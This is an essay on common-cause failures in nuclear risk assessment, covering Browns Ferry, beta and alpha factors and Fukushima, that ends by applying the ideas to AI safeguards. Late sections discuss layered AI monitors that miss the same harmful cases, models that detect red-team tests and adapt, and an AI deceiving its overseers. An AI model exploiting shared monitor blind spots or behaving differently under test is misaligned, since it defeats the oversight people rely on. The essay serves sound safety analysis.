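The Atomic Energy Commission had already seen how badly an estimate can go wrong when safeguards can fail together. One of the probability estimates for its unpublished 1965 accident study ranged from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹⁶ major accidents per reactor-year. At the lower figure, a reactor would have a major accident about once every 10¹⁶ years, or roughly 700,000 times the age of the universe. Bartel reports that the Commission attributed this range to the difficulty of estimating common-cause accidents.

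It is easy to arrive at a figure like 10⁻¹⁶. That is the probability that eight independent safeguards all fail when each fails once in 100 attempts. But if a single event with a probability of one in a million would disable all eight, the chance of losing them all is at least one in a million, which is ten billion times higher. Improving the individual safeguards would not lower that minimum. Samanta and Mitra credit the first article on such shared failures to Epler, who seriously doubted whether a reliability calculation that considers only random failures was useful at all.

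*Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) points out that independent failures also give warning. If an accident requires three independent failures, each with a 1 in 100 chance, then for every such accident there will be about 100 occasions on which the first two safeguards fail and the third holds, and engineers can study those. But a shared cause can disable all three safeguards the first time it occurs.

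### The Browns Ferry fire

On March 22, 1975, seven months before the final version of WASH-1400, a fire started at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama. Rubel (1976), in *Tiger in the Fault Tree Jungle*, attributed it to a maintenance error, using a flame to test a barrier for leaks. The fire burned in trays of electrical cables. The plant had violated safety rules that required a system's cables to run separately from its backup's, so that a fire in one tray could not disable both.

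Lewis and colleagues called the fire the most serious accident up to that time at a US commercial reactor of the ordinary water-cooled type. It disabled various safety systems that were supposed to be independent. The reactor had eleven relief valves, which keep the pressure low enough for ordinary pumps to replace the water that boils away. Seven failed early in the fire, and the other four failed after five and a half hours. The only water then came from a pump that normally drives the control rods, and that pump was too small to keep up for long. The staff repaired the valves in time and shut the reactor down safely.

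An appendix to WASH-1400 put the chance that such a fire would melt the core at 1 in 300. To calculate this, the analysts had to estimate how likely the last four valves were to have failed sooner, when the reactor was hotter and losing water faster. They assumed that the valves fail at random at a constant rate, with an average time to failure of five and a half hours. That gives a 63% chance of failure within that time.

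The valves ran on compressed air from a single shared tank, and they failed because the operators had used them so often that the tank was empty. The failures were therefore not random. Lewis and colleagues compared the calculation to watching a car cover 250 miles on a full tank of gas and concluding that it has roughly a one in seven chance of covering 500 miles on the next tank. The shared air tank was itself a common cause of failure, so four working valves did not provide four independent layers of protection.

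The reviewers declined to say whether 1 in 300 was too high or too low, because they found few truly random elements in what happened. Judging the figure would have meant putting a probability on events whose mechanism had nothing to do with chance. They did say that WASH-1400 doesn't present fire as an important way for accidents to start, and that improvisation by the people at the plant had saved the reactor. The event trees gave almost no credit for improvisation, so the study had largely left out both the danger of fire and the staff's ability to respond to it.

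### Why shared causes are hard to find in advance

Rubel, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, reviewed about two dozen common-mode failures, most of them real, and asked whether an analyst could have foreseen them. In one case, pieces of fish had clogged the cooling passages of an emergency engine. In another, somebody had put the wrong lubricant on an engine's starter gear. At one plant, three emergency generators had failed to take up their load because the cold engine room had made their speed governors sluggish.

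He split the probability of such a failure into three parts, which multiply:

P(shared failure) = P(weakness exists) × P(nobody fixes it in time) × P(an emergency triggers it)

The cold governors show why the last factor matters. Extreme cold can also cut off the outside power supply, and the generators have to start when that happens. Rubel therefore let the last factor range from 0.001 to 1. Every generator could pass a test on a mild day, but the test would not show how they would behave in extreme cold, when the plant needed them.

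For a cable fire like the one at Browns Ferry, Rubel estimated the three factors at 0.001 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.5, and 0.0001 to 0.5. He described these estimates as cursory, and their product runs from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 40, which is too wide a range to base a decision on. The factors are more useful as a list of places to intervene, since a plant can avoid creating a weakness, look for it afterward, or keep emergencies from triggering it.

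Rubel thought fault trees would not have helped much in finding the cause in most of his cases. A fault tree shows what follows if both engines lose their cooling, but someone has to think of fish as a possible cause. He did see a need for formal methods where one violent event, such as a storm or the rupture of a major component, hits many parts of a plant at once and their failures then damage other parts.

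Lewis and colleagues went further. They were not convinced that WASH-1400 had fully covered shared causes of failure, and thought the best protection was to deal with the events that start such failures. They listed eight, including fires, earthquakes, human error, large electrical failures, and floods or tsunamis. A tsunami disabled the backup power at Fukushima in 2011. Their advice is sensible for causes that people can identify, because a plant with good defenses against them depends less on estimates of how strongly its pump failures are linked.

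### A square root in place of data

Rasmussen's team still needed numbers for its fault trees but had very little data on shared failures, so it worked out the highest and lowest values the probability could have and took a point between them.

Suppose that an operator has to reopen two valves after maintenance and forgets each one with probability *p*. Forgetting both can't be more likely than forgetting one, so the probability of losing both is at most *p*. It equals *p* if forgetting one valve always means forgetting the other. If the two mistakes are independent, the probability is *p*². For *n* identical components, any of which could do the job alone, the same reasoning gives

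*p*ⁿ ≤ P(all fail) ≤ *p*

The lower limit assumes that one failure never makes another less likely. This is reasonable for most equipment, but it would be false for an operator who notices one mistake and then checks everything else.

The estimate was the geometric mean of the two limits, meaning the square root of their product:

P(all fail) = √(*p*ⁿ × *p*) = *p*^((*n*+1)/2)

With two valves and *p* = 0.001, the limits are 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻³ and the estimate is 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, about 32 times the lower limit and 1/32 of the upper limit. The team used this midpoint where it judged the components to be loosely linked. It justified the choice by assuming that the possible values follow a lognormal distribution, a bell curve on a scale where each step multiplies by ten, with the two limits equally far from the center.

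The method is simple and requires no records of shared failures, but it ties the chance of a second failure to the reliability of the individual component. Dividing the estimate for two valves by *p* gives the chance that an operator who has forgotten the first valve also forgets the second, which is the square root of *p*. That chance is 10% if *p* is 0.01 and 1% if *p* is 0.0001. So if a plant makes single mistakes 100 times rarer, the method also makes a second mistake 10 times less likely to follow the first, and there is no obvious reason why that should be so. Samanta and Mitra made the same complaint in general terms, that the method underestimates more as components become more reliable.

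### Three control rods

The calculation that most annoyed the reviewers concerned control rods, which operators push into a reactor's core to stop atoms from splitting. WASH-1400 estimated the probability that three particular neighboring rods in a boiling water reactor would all fail to go in. A single rod fails about once in 10,000 attempts.

- If the rods fail independently: 0.0001³ = 10⁻¹²
- If one failure in 100 involves all three rods: 0.01 × 0.0001 = 10⁻⁶
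- Geometric mean of the two: 10⁻⁹

Lewis and colleagues wrote that "the degree of arbitrariness in this procedure boggles the mind." They considered the lower figure absurdly small and saw no reason to think that the two figures were equally far from the truth, or to use a lognormal distribution. A normal distribution between the same limits gives their simple average, about 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is 500 times the lognormal result. The team also chose the upper figure. If it had used *p* itself, as in the general method, the geometric mean would have been 10⁻⁸.

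The square root also fits badly with the principle meant to justify it. The reviewers did not object to that principle, which is to consider several models of a system, give each a degree of belief and average the results. If there are only two models, one with independent rods and one with linked rods, the average depends almost entirely on the degree of belief in the linked model. At even odds, the average is 5 × 10⁻⁷. To bring it down to 10⁻⁹, an analyst would have to be 99.9% sure that the rods are independent, which is far more confidence than anyone had.

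Some evidence came later from a test at a US-designed boiling water reactor in Germany, which found that the whole emergency shutdown system didn't work. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staff counted this as one failure in 659 reactor-years, or 0.0015 a year. With monthly tests, a failed system would go unnoticed for about two weeks on average, so the chance that it wouldn't work in an emergency is 0.0015 × 2/52, or about 6 × 10⁻⁵. That is four to five times the WASH-1400 estimate for the whole system.

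A factor of five is not a large discrepancy in this field, particularly when the estimate rests on a single failure. One event in 659 years is compatible with a true rate about 40 times lower or five times higher. The final figure may have been tolerable even though one of the steps behind it was indefensible, and a reader of WASH-1400 had no way to tell. When data are this sparse, Lewis and colleagues preferred to report only the limits, as long as these are narrow enough to be useful, and to carry them through the calculation. They also thought the Commission's staff should have given up its "stubborn defense of this indefensible calculation" long before.

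### Counting shared failures

Fleming, at the reactor company Gulf General Atomics, took a different approach and counted. His beta-factor model divides a component's failures into those that it suffers alone and those that it shares with its twins. Beta (β) is the shared fraction:

β = shared failure rate / total failure rate

For a pair of pumps that each fail with probability *p*, the chance of losing both is approximately

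P(both fail) = β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)²

The left-hand term is the probability that a shared cause disables both safeguards, and the squared term is the probability that both fail from separate faults. With *p* = 0.001 and β = 0.1, the shared cause contributes 10⁻⁴ and the separate faults only 8 × 10⁻⁷. Multiplying the two safeguards' failure probabilities counts only separate faults, which add little to the total when the equipment is reliable.

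Samanta and Mitra report that Fleming and his colleague Raabe estimated β for six types of component and found values closely clustered between 0.1 and 0.2. Fleming and Raabe thought that β might be a more fundamental measure than the shared failure rate. If so, an analyst could estimate the shared rate by multiplying a single component's failure rate, for which records exist, by about 0.15.

The models give very different answers for a plant whose components each fail once in 1,000 attempts:

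| Identical components, all of which must fail | Independent | Geometric mean | Beta factor (β = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ |
| 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | about 10⁻⁴ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁶ | about 10⁻⁴ |
| 4 | 10⁻¹² | 3.2 × 10⁻⁸ | about 10⁻⁴ |

If failures are independent, every extra pump cuts the chance of losing all the pumps by a factor of 1,000. Under the geometric mean, every extra pump cuts it by a factor of about 32. Under the beta factor, the first spare pump cuts it by a factor of ten, and further identical pumps barely reduce it. An owner with money for a third identical pump should probably spend it on something else, such as a pump of a different make, a separate room, or a second maintenance crew. Each of these could lower β, and halving β halves the chance of losing all the pumps.

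The table doesn't show which column is correct. The beta-factor column is flat because the model assumes that a shared cause always disables every component in the group, and that assumption is sometimes wrong.

### Objections to beta

Samanta and Mitra collected the early criticism. Apostolakis did not accept that β's narrow range of values made it fundamental. He also noted that the model needs failure rates per hour, but many important failures, such as a generator not starting or a valve left shut, are counted per attempt. Edwards and Watson objected to the ratio itself, because nobody had shown that shared and separate failures are similar enough in kind for one to be a fixed fraction of the other.

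A small calculation supports Edwards and Watson. Suppose that better bearings halve the separate failures of the pumps in the table, from 0.0009 to 0.00045, but leave shared causes at 0.0001. Total failures fall to 0.00055. The chance of losing both pumps hardly changes, and β rises to 0.18, but an analyst who keeps β at 0.1 will conclude that the chance has dropped by almost half. Using the geometric mean overstates the drop even more.

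Samanta and Mitra also objected that the usual procedure gives a fault that disables two of three pumps the same weight as one that disables all three.

One way around this is to give every possible combination of components its own failure rate. Vesely proposed such a model, and analysts used it for control rods. Two components need three rates, but four need 15, and there is rarely enough data to estimate that many. As a compromise, US plants today mostly use models that track only how many components fail. In the alpha-factor model, α₂ is the fraction of failure events in which exactly two components in a group fail, α₃ the fraction in which exactly three fail, and so on.

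In an invented record of 1,000 failure events in groups of three pumps, one pump fails in 960 events, two fail in 30, and all three fail in 10, so α₃ is 0.01. Of the 1,050 pump failures, 90 happened along with at least one other, which makes β about 0.086. If each pump fails once in 1,000 attempts, the chance of losing all three is 8.6 × 10⁻⁵ using the beta factor and 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ using the alpha factors. The second estimate is a third of the first because most shared failures in this record left one pump working. The third pump therefore reduces the risk, but by much less than the factor of 1,000 it would provide if the pumps failed independently.

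### Failure records and practice in 2026

Estimating alpha factors requires a long record of failures. In the United States, Idaho National Laboratory keeps such a record for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in a database of common-cause failures. The laboratory's staff search plants' reports of equipment failures, pick out the shared failures and code them, according to an NRC guide to the database. The laboratory now updates its estimates every five years, according to *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The current estimates use failures from 2006 to 2020.

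The estimates depend heavily on the type of equipment. Compared with the average for all equipment, the starting values used before adding data for a particular component are 20% to 100% higher for valves, two to three times as high for strainers, which keep debris out of the cooling water, and 40% to 70% lower for pumps and generators. Ma and colleagues favor using the separate values, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier hope that a single β would work for all equipment.

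Wishart, Kiper and Beckton (2026), in *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method*, quote an average α₂ of 0.0205 for pairs of components, which means that about 2% of failure events disable both components. Each of those events involves two component failures, so about 4% of individual failures are shared, compared with Fleming and Raabe's 10% to 20%. The geometric mean implies a shared fraction of √*p*, or 3.2% for a pair of components with *p* = 0.001. This is close to 4% only by coincidence, and the estimate is poor for components that are much more or much less reliable.

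The cause of a failure matters as much as the equipment. For failures caused by extreme environmental conditions, α₂ is 0.219, more than ten times the average. Debris that blocks a plant's water intake, for instance, is likely to cut off everything that draws from it. Wishart and colleagues argue against treating these as random shared failures. The storm that brings the debris may also force the plant to shut down, so the event tree should start with the storm and treat the blocked intake as a consequence. The same approach would apply to Rubel's frozen governors.

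The Idaho laboratory has tried to give each group of causes its own alpha factors to help judge how serious a particular lapse was. When an inspector finds a deficiency that could have affected every redundant component, the NRC raises its estimate of the probability of a common-cause failure. This increase often accounts for much of the lapse's estimated risk. Plant owners object that the general figure includes causes that had nothing to do with the lapse.

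Failures are hard to sort by cause. In one official example, a pump failed because a steam leak had made the air in the room humid and maintenance workers had not sealed the pump's control cabinet. The failure could be classed as environmental or human, but the database allows only one cause. Sorting by cause also leaves very few failures in each category. About a quarter of the cause-based estimates have an error factor above 20, which means roughly that the top of the plausible range is more than 20 times the middle. For one estimate in twenty, the error factor is above 10,000. Wishart and colleagues would drop every estimate with an error factor above 20 and, where an analyst really needs a number, ask experts instead.

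The data are also getting scarcer. According to Ma and colleagues, the database gained 32.8 shared failures a year between 1997 and 2001 but only 3.3 a year between 2017 and 2020. Complete failures, in which every component in the group is lost, fell from five a year to one every two years. If plants still report failures as fully as they did before, the equipment has become much safer. But analysts have fewer failures to count, and they expect to need a new method eventually.

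Digital control systems pose a further difficulty, and the one closest to AI. Ma and colleagues distinguish two problems. Redundant copies of a program that do the same job may all fail together, which is an ordinary common-cause failure. But a single digital fault may also disable many different machines that depend on it. Analysts should model that dependence in the fault tree, not with an alpha factor, because it is part of the design. In July 2026 the laboratory was still studying whether operating records could provide figures for digital equipment.

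Two copies of the same program are identical, whereas two pumps of the same make differ slightly in their bearings and wear. An input that makes one copy fail will normally make the other fail too, so β can be close to 1 and a second copy protects against little except broken hardware.

### Correlated inputs in AI risk models

Most current AI risk models treat their inputs as independent, and Jackson and colleagues write in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that this is rarely justified. They explain that modelers do it because correlations are difficult to estimate. A model with five inputs has ten pairs that might be correlated, and one with ten inputs has 45. Modelers would need an estimate for each pair, usually from experts who already find it hard to estimate the individual probabilities.

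The error can be large. Imagine a task with five steps, all of which have to succeed. Nobody knows how good the AI system is. Either it is strong and completes each step with probability 0.9, or it is weak and completes each step with probability 0.1, and the two are equally likely. The average for each step is 0.5, and multiplying the averages gives

0.5⁵ = 0.031

But a strong system is strong at every step. The correct calculation works out the whole task for each case and then averages:

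½ × 0.9⁵ + ½ × 0.1⁵ = 0.295

Multiplying the averages gives an estimate that is too low by a factor of more than nine, even though every input was right. Collecting more expert opinions about each step wouldn't help, because the mistake is in how the steps are combined. A Monte Carlo simulation makes the same mistake if it draws each step's value independently, because it will often simulate systems that are very good at one step and very bad at the next.

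SaferAI's rule of using one expert per simulation run preserves some of the correlation, but it doesn't link that expert's answers for different steps. An expert who says "somewhere between 0.1 and 0.9" for five steps may well mean that the five probabilities are either all high or all low.

Correlation doesn't always make things worse. Suppose there are five routes to a goal, each with a 50% chance of working, and one is enough. The chance that at least one works is 97% if the routes are independent, but only 70% if they all depend on the same unknown ability, as in the example above. In the safety case with ten claims at 99% each, confidence in the conclusion rises from about 90% if the claims are independent to 99% if they are all true or all false together. So assuming independence is not cautious or reckless in general. It underestimates the chance that everything happens together, which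 makes the risk look too low when the events are safeguard failures, but too high when they are the claims in a safety argument being true.

A Bayesian network can represent these links. The five-step example needs only one extra node, for the system's general ability, with an arrow to each step. But Jackson and colleagues warn that a node's probability table can grow exponentially. A node that depends on ten yes-or-no factors needs 1,024 separate probabilities. It is probably better to model a few well-chosen common factors than to try to capture every correlation. General ability is the obvious one to start with, and the attacker's skill might be another.

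### Layers built on similar models

Developers can also use AI models as safeguards. One model might screen requests, another watch what an AI agent does, and a third review the results. To apply Fleming's arithmetic with invented numbers, suppose each model misses one harmful case in 100. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss one case in a million. If a tenth of each model's misses are cases that all of them miss, all three miss one case in 1,000. Adding a fourth monitor of the same kind would hardly change that rate.

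There are good reasons to expect monitors to make the same mistakes. Two monitors may be copies of one model with different instructions, or may have learned from much the same text and the same examples of harmful behavior. If the examples left something out, neither model could learn it from them. Monitors may also all read one activity log. If the log stops recording, they all lose their input at once, just as four valves at Browns Ferry lost their shared air supply. That kind of failure belongs in the fault tree as a single cause and doesn't need a β.

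Even monitors with nothing in common can miss the same cases, because some cases are simply harder than others. Say that nine harmful cases in ten are easy, and each monitor misses 0.1% of them, while the tenth is hard, and each monitor misses 10%. Overall, each misses 1.09%. Squaring that gives a chance of about 1 in 8,400 that two monitors both miss a case. But nearly all of the double misses come from the hard cases, and the true figure is about 1 in 1,000:

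0.9 × 0.001² + 0.1 × 0.1² = 0.001

In this example, the two monitors never influence each other, and their mistakes on any given case are independent. Multiplying their average error rates still understates how often both fail, because both make more mistakes on hard cases. The estimate will be even further off if hard cases are more common in real use than in the developer's tests, which is likely when people are deliberately looking for them.

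The most informative measurement for a pair of safeguards is the share of one's misses that the other also misses. If two monitors each miss 1% of harmful cases, but one misses 30% of the cases the other missed, the pair misses 0.3%, whereas multiplying their miss rates would give 0.01%. A developer that reports only the separate miss rates leaves out the number needed to calculate how often both fail. The same measurement also tests whether the safeguards are diverse. A model from another company, a simple rule that limits what an agent can touch, or a human reviewer might each make different mistakes, but the fact that a model comes from another company is not evidence that it does.

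AI developers have an advantage over reactor engineers here because they can run the same thousands of test cases through every monitor in an afternoon, while the Idaho database took decades and depended on real breakdowns. But to show with 95% confidence that a set of monitors jointly misses fewer than one case in a million, a developer would need about three million representative test cases without a single joint miss. Records from real use are of limited help so far. Jackson and colleagues note that incident databases often record that something happened but not which AI tools or abilities were involved, which makes it hard to work out which safeguards failed, let alone whether they failed for the same reason.

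## Accidents and attacks the model leaves out

Modeling shared causes correctly doesn't help with an accident that nobody listed. Completeness is the extent to which a risk model includes every scenario that matters, and a simple sum shows the difficulty:

total frequency = listed accidents + omitted accidents

Adding up the risks of the listed accidents gives a lower bound on the total risk, because omitted accidents can only add to it. An upper bound also requires a limit on the risk from what is missing. Even the lower bound holds only if the listed risks are estimated accurately. An analyst who ignores operators' ability to improvise may overestimate the listed risks by more than the omitted accidents would add.

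Kaplan and Garrick suggested adding a single row to the risk table to cover all the scenarios nobody has thought of. The main evidence for that row's probability is that no such accident has happened yet. If *N* reactor-years pass without one, an analyst can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/*N* per reactor-year. Showing with that confidence that unlisted accidents happen less than once in 100,000 reactor-years would take about 300,000 reactor-years without one, and the world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 in total.

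### What the reviewers asked for

Lewis and colleagues thought it superficial to object that every such analysis is incomplete by definition. In their view, nobody can list every accident, and the missing ones matter only if they would change the overall risk by a factor of two or more. Analysts have to show "with reasonable assurance" that they have left out only small contributions to the risk.

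Some of the accidents missing from WASH-1400 were sequences that Rasmussen's team had identified and then dropped as too improbable. An analyst can bound their contribution by adding up their frequencies. If there were 10,000 of them, each with a frequency of one in a billion per reactor-year, together they would contribute 1 in 100,000, or a fifth of the study's headline figure. The team maintained that the combined frequency of the dropped sequences was small. The reviewers had no reason to doubt this, but they hadn't checked it.

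Adding up the listed accident sequences cannot bound the risk from those nobody listed, so the reviewers relied on experience. In the three years since the study, nobody had found a new sequence that would double or triple its estimate. Several hundred reactor-years of operation had produced no warning signs of an unlisted type of accident, with the possible exception of Browns Ferry. Some reviewers concluded that the missing sequences might raise the estimate by a small multiple, but not by a factor of ten. Others had a "nagging uncertainty" that something would turn up.

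One reviewer, the physicist Frank von Hippel, went further. He doubted that the method could ever show with high confidence that the combined probability of all accident sequences, known and unknown, was well below the limit set by experience. The numbers seem to support him. Even if the true rate had been one core melt in 400 reactor-years, 50 times the WASH-1400 figure, the chance of seeing no melts in the first 400 reactor-years would have been better than one in three.

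### Fires, earthquakes and mistakes

WASH-1400 concluded that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people contributed negligibly to the risk. The reviewers were unconvinced, partly because of how the study had chosen its event trees.

Defenders of the study argued that a shared cause can melt a core only through an event tree that ends in a melt, so inventing new "what ifs" added nothing. The reviewers replied that the study had kept only trees that looked reasonably probable under ordinary analysis. For example, a sequence that needs three failures, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000, has a probability of one in a billion if the failures are treated as independent, so the analyst drops it. But if an earthquake that comes once in 10,000 years would cause all three failures, the sequence happens once in 10,000 years.

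The earthquake estimate was also flawed. Rasmussen's team reasoned that severe earthquakes are rare at any one site, that plants are built to withstand them, and that at least two safety systems would have to fail before the core melted. But the team didn't account for the number of pairs that could fail, which is 45 for a plant with ten systems. It also calculated the chance of both systems in a pair failing by the same square-root method that the reviewers had condemned for the control rods. An earthquake shakes the whole plant at once, and mistakes in design or construction can remove much of the safety margin. Hsieh and Okrent allowed for such mistakes in a 1976 study and found that earthquakes might contribute significantly to the risk.

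The Browns Ferry fire, which had begun with a mistake, counted against the study's conclusions about both fires and people.

The reviewers also worried about design defects, which don't appear in failure records until they cause a failure. One of their examples was the DC-10 airliner, whose hydraulic lines ran along the structure between the baggage hold and the cabin. When a baggage door failed in flight, that structure buckled. A fault tree built from the failure rates of doors and hydraulic lines would not have shown that one failure could cause the other.

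Lewis and colleagues argued that no one had shown these causes to be negligible, though they didn't claim that any of them dominated the risk. It seems right to put the burden of proof on those who treat a cause as negligible.

### What the later studies added

In *Severe Accident Risks* (1990), usually called NUREG-1150, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission reassessed Surry, Peach Bottom and three other plants. For Surry and Peach Bottom, it estimated the contributions of fire and earthquakes separately. It gave two earthquake figures because two groups of specialists disagreed about how often the ground would shake.

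| Core damage per million reactor-years | Surry | Peach Bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that start inside the plant's systems | 40 | 4.5 |
| Fire | 11 | 20 |
| Earthquakes, lower estimate | 25 | 3.1 |
| Earthquakes, higher estimate | 120 | 77 |
| Total | 76 to 171 | 28 to 102 |

Including fire and earthquakes roughly doubled Surry's total on the lower estimate and quadrupled it on the higher one. At Peach Bottom, it multiplied the total by between 6 and 23, and fire alone contributed more than four times as much as all the failures in the top row. Peach Bottom's increase was so large partly because its top-row figure had become so small. WASH-1400 had estimated about 30 core melts per million reactor-years there, and adding the 1990 figures for fire and earthquakes would have multiplied that estimate by about two to four. With either starting figure, the reviewers had been right to object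 to calling these risks "negligible".

Reactors can also have accidents while they are shut down, when workers have opened some systems and taken others out of service. A 1990s study of the Surry plant for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission examined one such state, in which operators have partly drained the cooling system for maintenance. It estimated about five core-damage accidents per million years from internal failures, an eighth of the full-power figure, even though the plant spends only a small part of the year in that state.

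By then the Commission had asked every US plant owner to look for weaknesses of this kind. Its 1988 request included floods from burst pipes and tanks inside the plant, and a 1991 supplement added earthquakes, fires, high winds and external floods.

### Fukushima

The Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan had six reactors beside the sea. Its original 1960s license assumed a tsunami of about 3 meters, based on waves from a 1960 earthquake in Chile. The owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), raised the figure to 5.7 meters in 2002 and to 6.1 meters in 2009. Each figure was a single design height, much like the old "credible" accidents, with no estimate of the probability of a higher wave.

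The plant's probabilistic assessments covered failures that began inside the plant but not tsunamis. TEPCO had also planned to supply a reactor that lost power from the one next to it, which works only if the second reactor still has power.

On March 11, 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake cut off the Fukushima Daiichi plant's outside electricity supply. The three running reactors shut down, and the emergency diesel generators started as intended. Less than an hour later, a tsunami about 14 meters high swept over the ground at Units 1 to 4, which was 10 meters above sea level. It wrecked the seawater pumps and flooded the rooms that held most of the generators and switchgear. Only one of the plant's 13 generators, at Unit 6 on higher ground, could still supply power, and it prevented meltdowns at Units 5 and 6. The cores of Units 1, 2 and 3 melted. Unit 4 had no fuel in its reactor, but its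 building exploded because hydrogen had leaked in from Unit 3 through connected vent pipes.

An accident left out of the model can add more risk than all the accidents in it. If a wave high enough to flood the generators came once in 1,000 years and always caused a meltdown, it would add a risk of 1 in 1,000 per year, which is 20 times the entire WASH-1400 estimate. Better failure rates for pumps and valves would barely change the combined total.

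Defenders of PRA point out that analysts had the tools but didn't apply them to this hazard. Lewis and colleagues listed tsunamis among shared causes in 1978. A 1983 assessment of the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire considered accidents at two reactors. TEPCO's engineers published a probabilistic method for tsunamis in 2006, and in 2008 the company calculated that waves at Fukushima Daiichi could run up to 15.7 meters. That calculation used a government panel's view that a great earthquake could happen anywhere along the offshore trench. TEPCO asked a committee of civil engineers to study the matter, and hadn't raised its defenses when the tsunami came.

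The defense is correct that the tsunami was a foreseeable accident people had decided not to count, and that a probabilistic analysis of the site would have included waves higher than 6 meters. But if a risk estimate can omit a cause that its owner has already calculated, its completeness depends on the owner as well as the method, and an outsider who sees only the total can't tell what is missing.

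### Two reactors on one site

The accident also renewed interest in sites with more than one reactor. Most assessments treated each reactor alone, and NUREG-1150 didn't consider simultaneous accidents at several reactors. *NRC-RES’ Sitewide, All Hazards Level 3 PRA Project* (Cooper and Kuritzky, 2026) reports results for a US site with two nearly identical reactors. Each reactor has an estimated 125 core-damage accidents per million years of operation from all hazards, and accidents that damage both cores have an estimated frequency of 13 per million years.

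If the reactors were independent, the chance of damage to both in the same year would be 0.000125², or about 0.016 in a million. The estimate is roughly 800 times higher. Adding the single-reactor figures gives 250 accidents per million years, but this counts each double accident twice, so the total for the site is 237. The simple sum is therefore almost right, but it doesn't show how often both reactors are damaged together, and those are the worst accidents.

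Earthquakes cause 53% of the double accidents. Loss of cooling water to the plant's equipment causes 25%, loss of outside power 14%, wind 6% and fire 2%. Damage to the two reactors becomes more closely linked as the shaking gets stronger. The weakest earthquakes in the study, with peak accelerations of 0.1 to 0.3 times gravity, happen about once in 600 years, and about one in 20,000 of them damages both cores. Earthquakes with peak accelerations about equal to gravity happen about once in 235,000 years, and nearly half of them damage both cores.

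These figures depend on assumptions about how often both reactors fail together. For most shared equipment failures, the analysts assumed a 20% chance that the failure would extend to the second reactor, because they had too little data to estimate it. They also assumed that an earthquake affects matching parts of the two reactors identically, which Cooper and Kuritzky regard as somewhat pessimistic. The calculation describes the plant as it was in 2012, before the industry added portable emergency equipment. It covers only reactors at power, so even an estimate for "all hazards" omits double accidents during shutdown.

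### Sabotage

WASH-1400 doesn't estimate the risk from sabotage. Lewis and colleagues thought this was proper, since nobody could estimate the probability with any confidence. Rasmussen's team was somewhat reassured by other analyses. The heavy shielding and thick-walled pipes that protect a plant from accidents also protect it from saboteurs, and the worst sabotage shouldn't be worse than the worst accident. Lewis and colleagues added that a saboteur would find it much easier to force a shutdown and an expensive repair than to melt the core.

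In Kaplan and Garrick's table, sabotage would therefore have a limit on its damage but no probability. The limit is still useful because a saboteur can't release more radioactivity than the plant contains, even with a plan that no analyst has listed.

The claim that accident protections also stop saboteurs is only partly convincing. A thick wall protects against both accidents and sabotage, but a spare pump mostly protects against chance failures, because someone who wants to disable the cooling and can reach both pumps will disable both.

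The reviewers were more willing to analyze war. They thought conventional war was too likely to ignore in much of the world, and that damage to reactors there could add substantially to the public risk. Reactors in those places might need different designs and sites, and the reviewers suggested that studies using WASH-1400's methods could help choose them. Russian forces seized Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in March 2022.

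### Opponents who choose the weakest path

A more basic problem is that attackers respond to defenses. Suppose 80% of attackers try a plant's main gate, where 10% succeed, and the rest try the fence, where 8% succeed. Overall, 9.6% succeed. The owner then strengthens the gate so that only 1% succeed there.

- If attackers keep to their old habits: 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.08 = 2.4%
- If they all switch to the fence: 8%

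An analyst who uses fixed frequencies expects the new gate to prevent three-quarters of successful attacks, but it prevents only a sixth. Pipe failures are different, because strengthening the large pipes doesn't make the small ones break more often.

Game theory handles the switch by having the attacker choose the best route after seeing the defenses. Suppose a single guard can watch either of two gates, and nobody gets through a watched gate. An attacker gets through the east gate with probability 0.6 when it is unwatched and through the west gate with probability 0.3. A guard who always watches the east gate leaves the attacker a 0.3 chance at the west. If the guard watches the east gate on a randomly chosen two-thirds of nights, the attacker's chance is 0.2 at either gate:

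0.6 × ⅓ = 0.3 × ⅔ = 0.2

No other schedule does better. In 2007, police at Los Angeles airport began using software based on this idea to schedule checkpoints and dog patrols.

The result is an upper limit on the attacker's chance of success, which a fault tree can't provide here, but it covers only the gates in the game, not a tunnel that the defender doesn't know about. It is also a probability per attempt, so it doesn't indicate how many attempts there will be.

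Scenario-based methods assume that an attack is attempted, so analysts don't have to estimate the number of attempts. US regulators, for example, specify the kind of attacker that a nuclear plant's guards must be able to defeat. This requirement resembles the "credible accident" and has the same weakness, because a plant's owner can meet it without knowing how likely a stronger attacker is.

The US terrorism insurance program also uses scenarios. In one, a car bomb in Atlanta scatters 15,000 curies of radioactive cesium, which the wind carries about 10 kilometers. Insurers have to estimate what they would pay for the damage, which they can do without estimating the probability of such an attack.

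### AI systems and the open list

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson et al.) argues that engineers in fields such as nuclear power can specify and bound the ways a system fails, but that nobody can do so for general-purpose AI. Fukushima suggests that this overstates what nuclear engineers can do. Still, the worst reactor accidents involve fuel that has lost its cooling, so an analyst can start from that well-defined failure and work backward. A general-purpose AI system has no single kind of disaster to start from. It might deceive the people in charge of it, disrupt a power grid or help someone make a weapon, and each of these needs a separate analysis.

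The list of possible accidents also grows after the assessment. A reactor that began operating in 1972 still does the same job, boiling water, but a model that answered questions when its developer tested it may later get access to email, a bank account or other AI systems. Every new connection makes new accidents possible, even if the model hasn't changed.

Attackers who use AI can switch routes, as intruders can go around a fence. If one company blocks dangerous requests, some of the people making them will move to another company's model or one they can run themselves. The first company will record a large fall in misuse, but the total harm may have fallen much less. Defenders adapt too, so an estimate that assumes fixed defenses can overstate the risk.

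Testing adds another lower bound. Wisakanto and colleagues stress that tests can show that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one, because the testers may not have found the right way to bring it out. They also note that red teams, which try to provoke harmful behavior, struggle with models that can detect a test and adapt to it.

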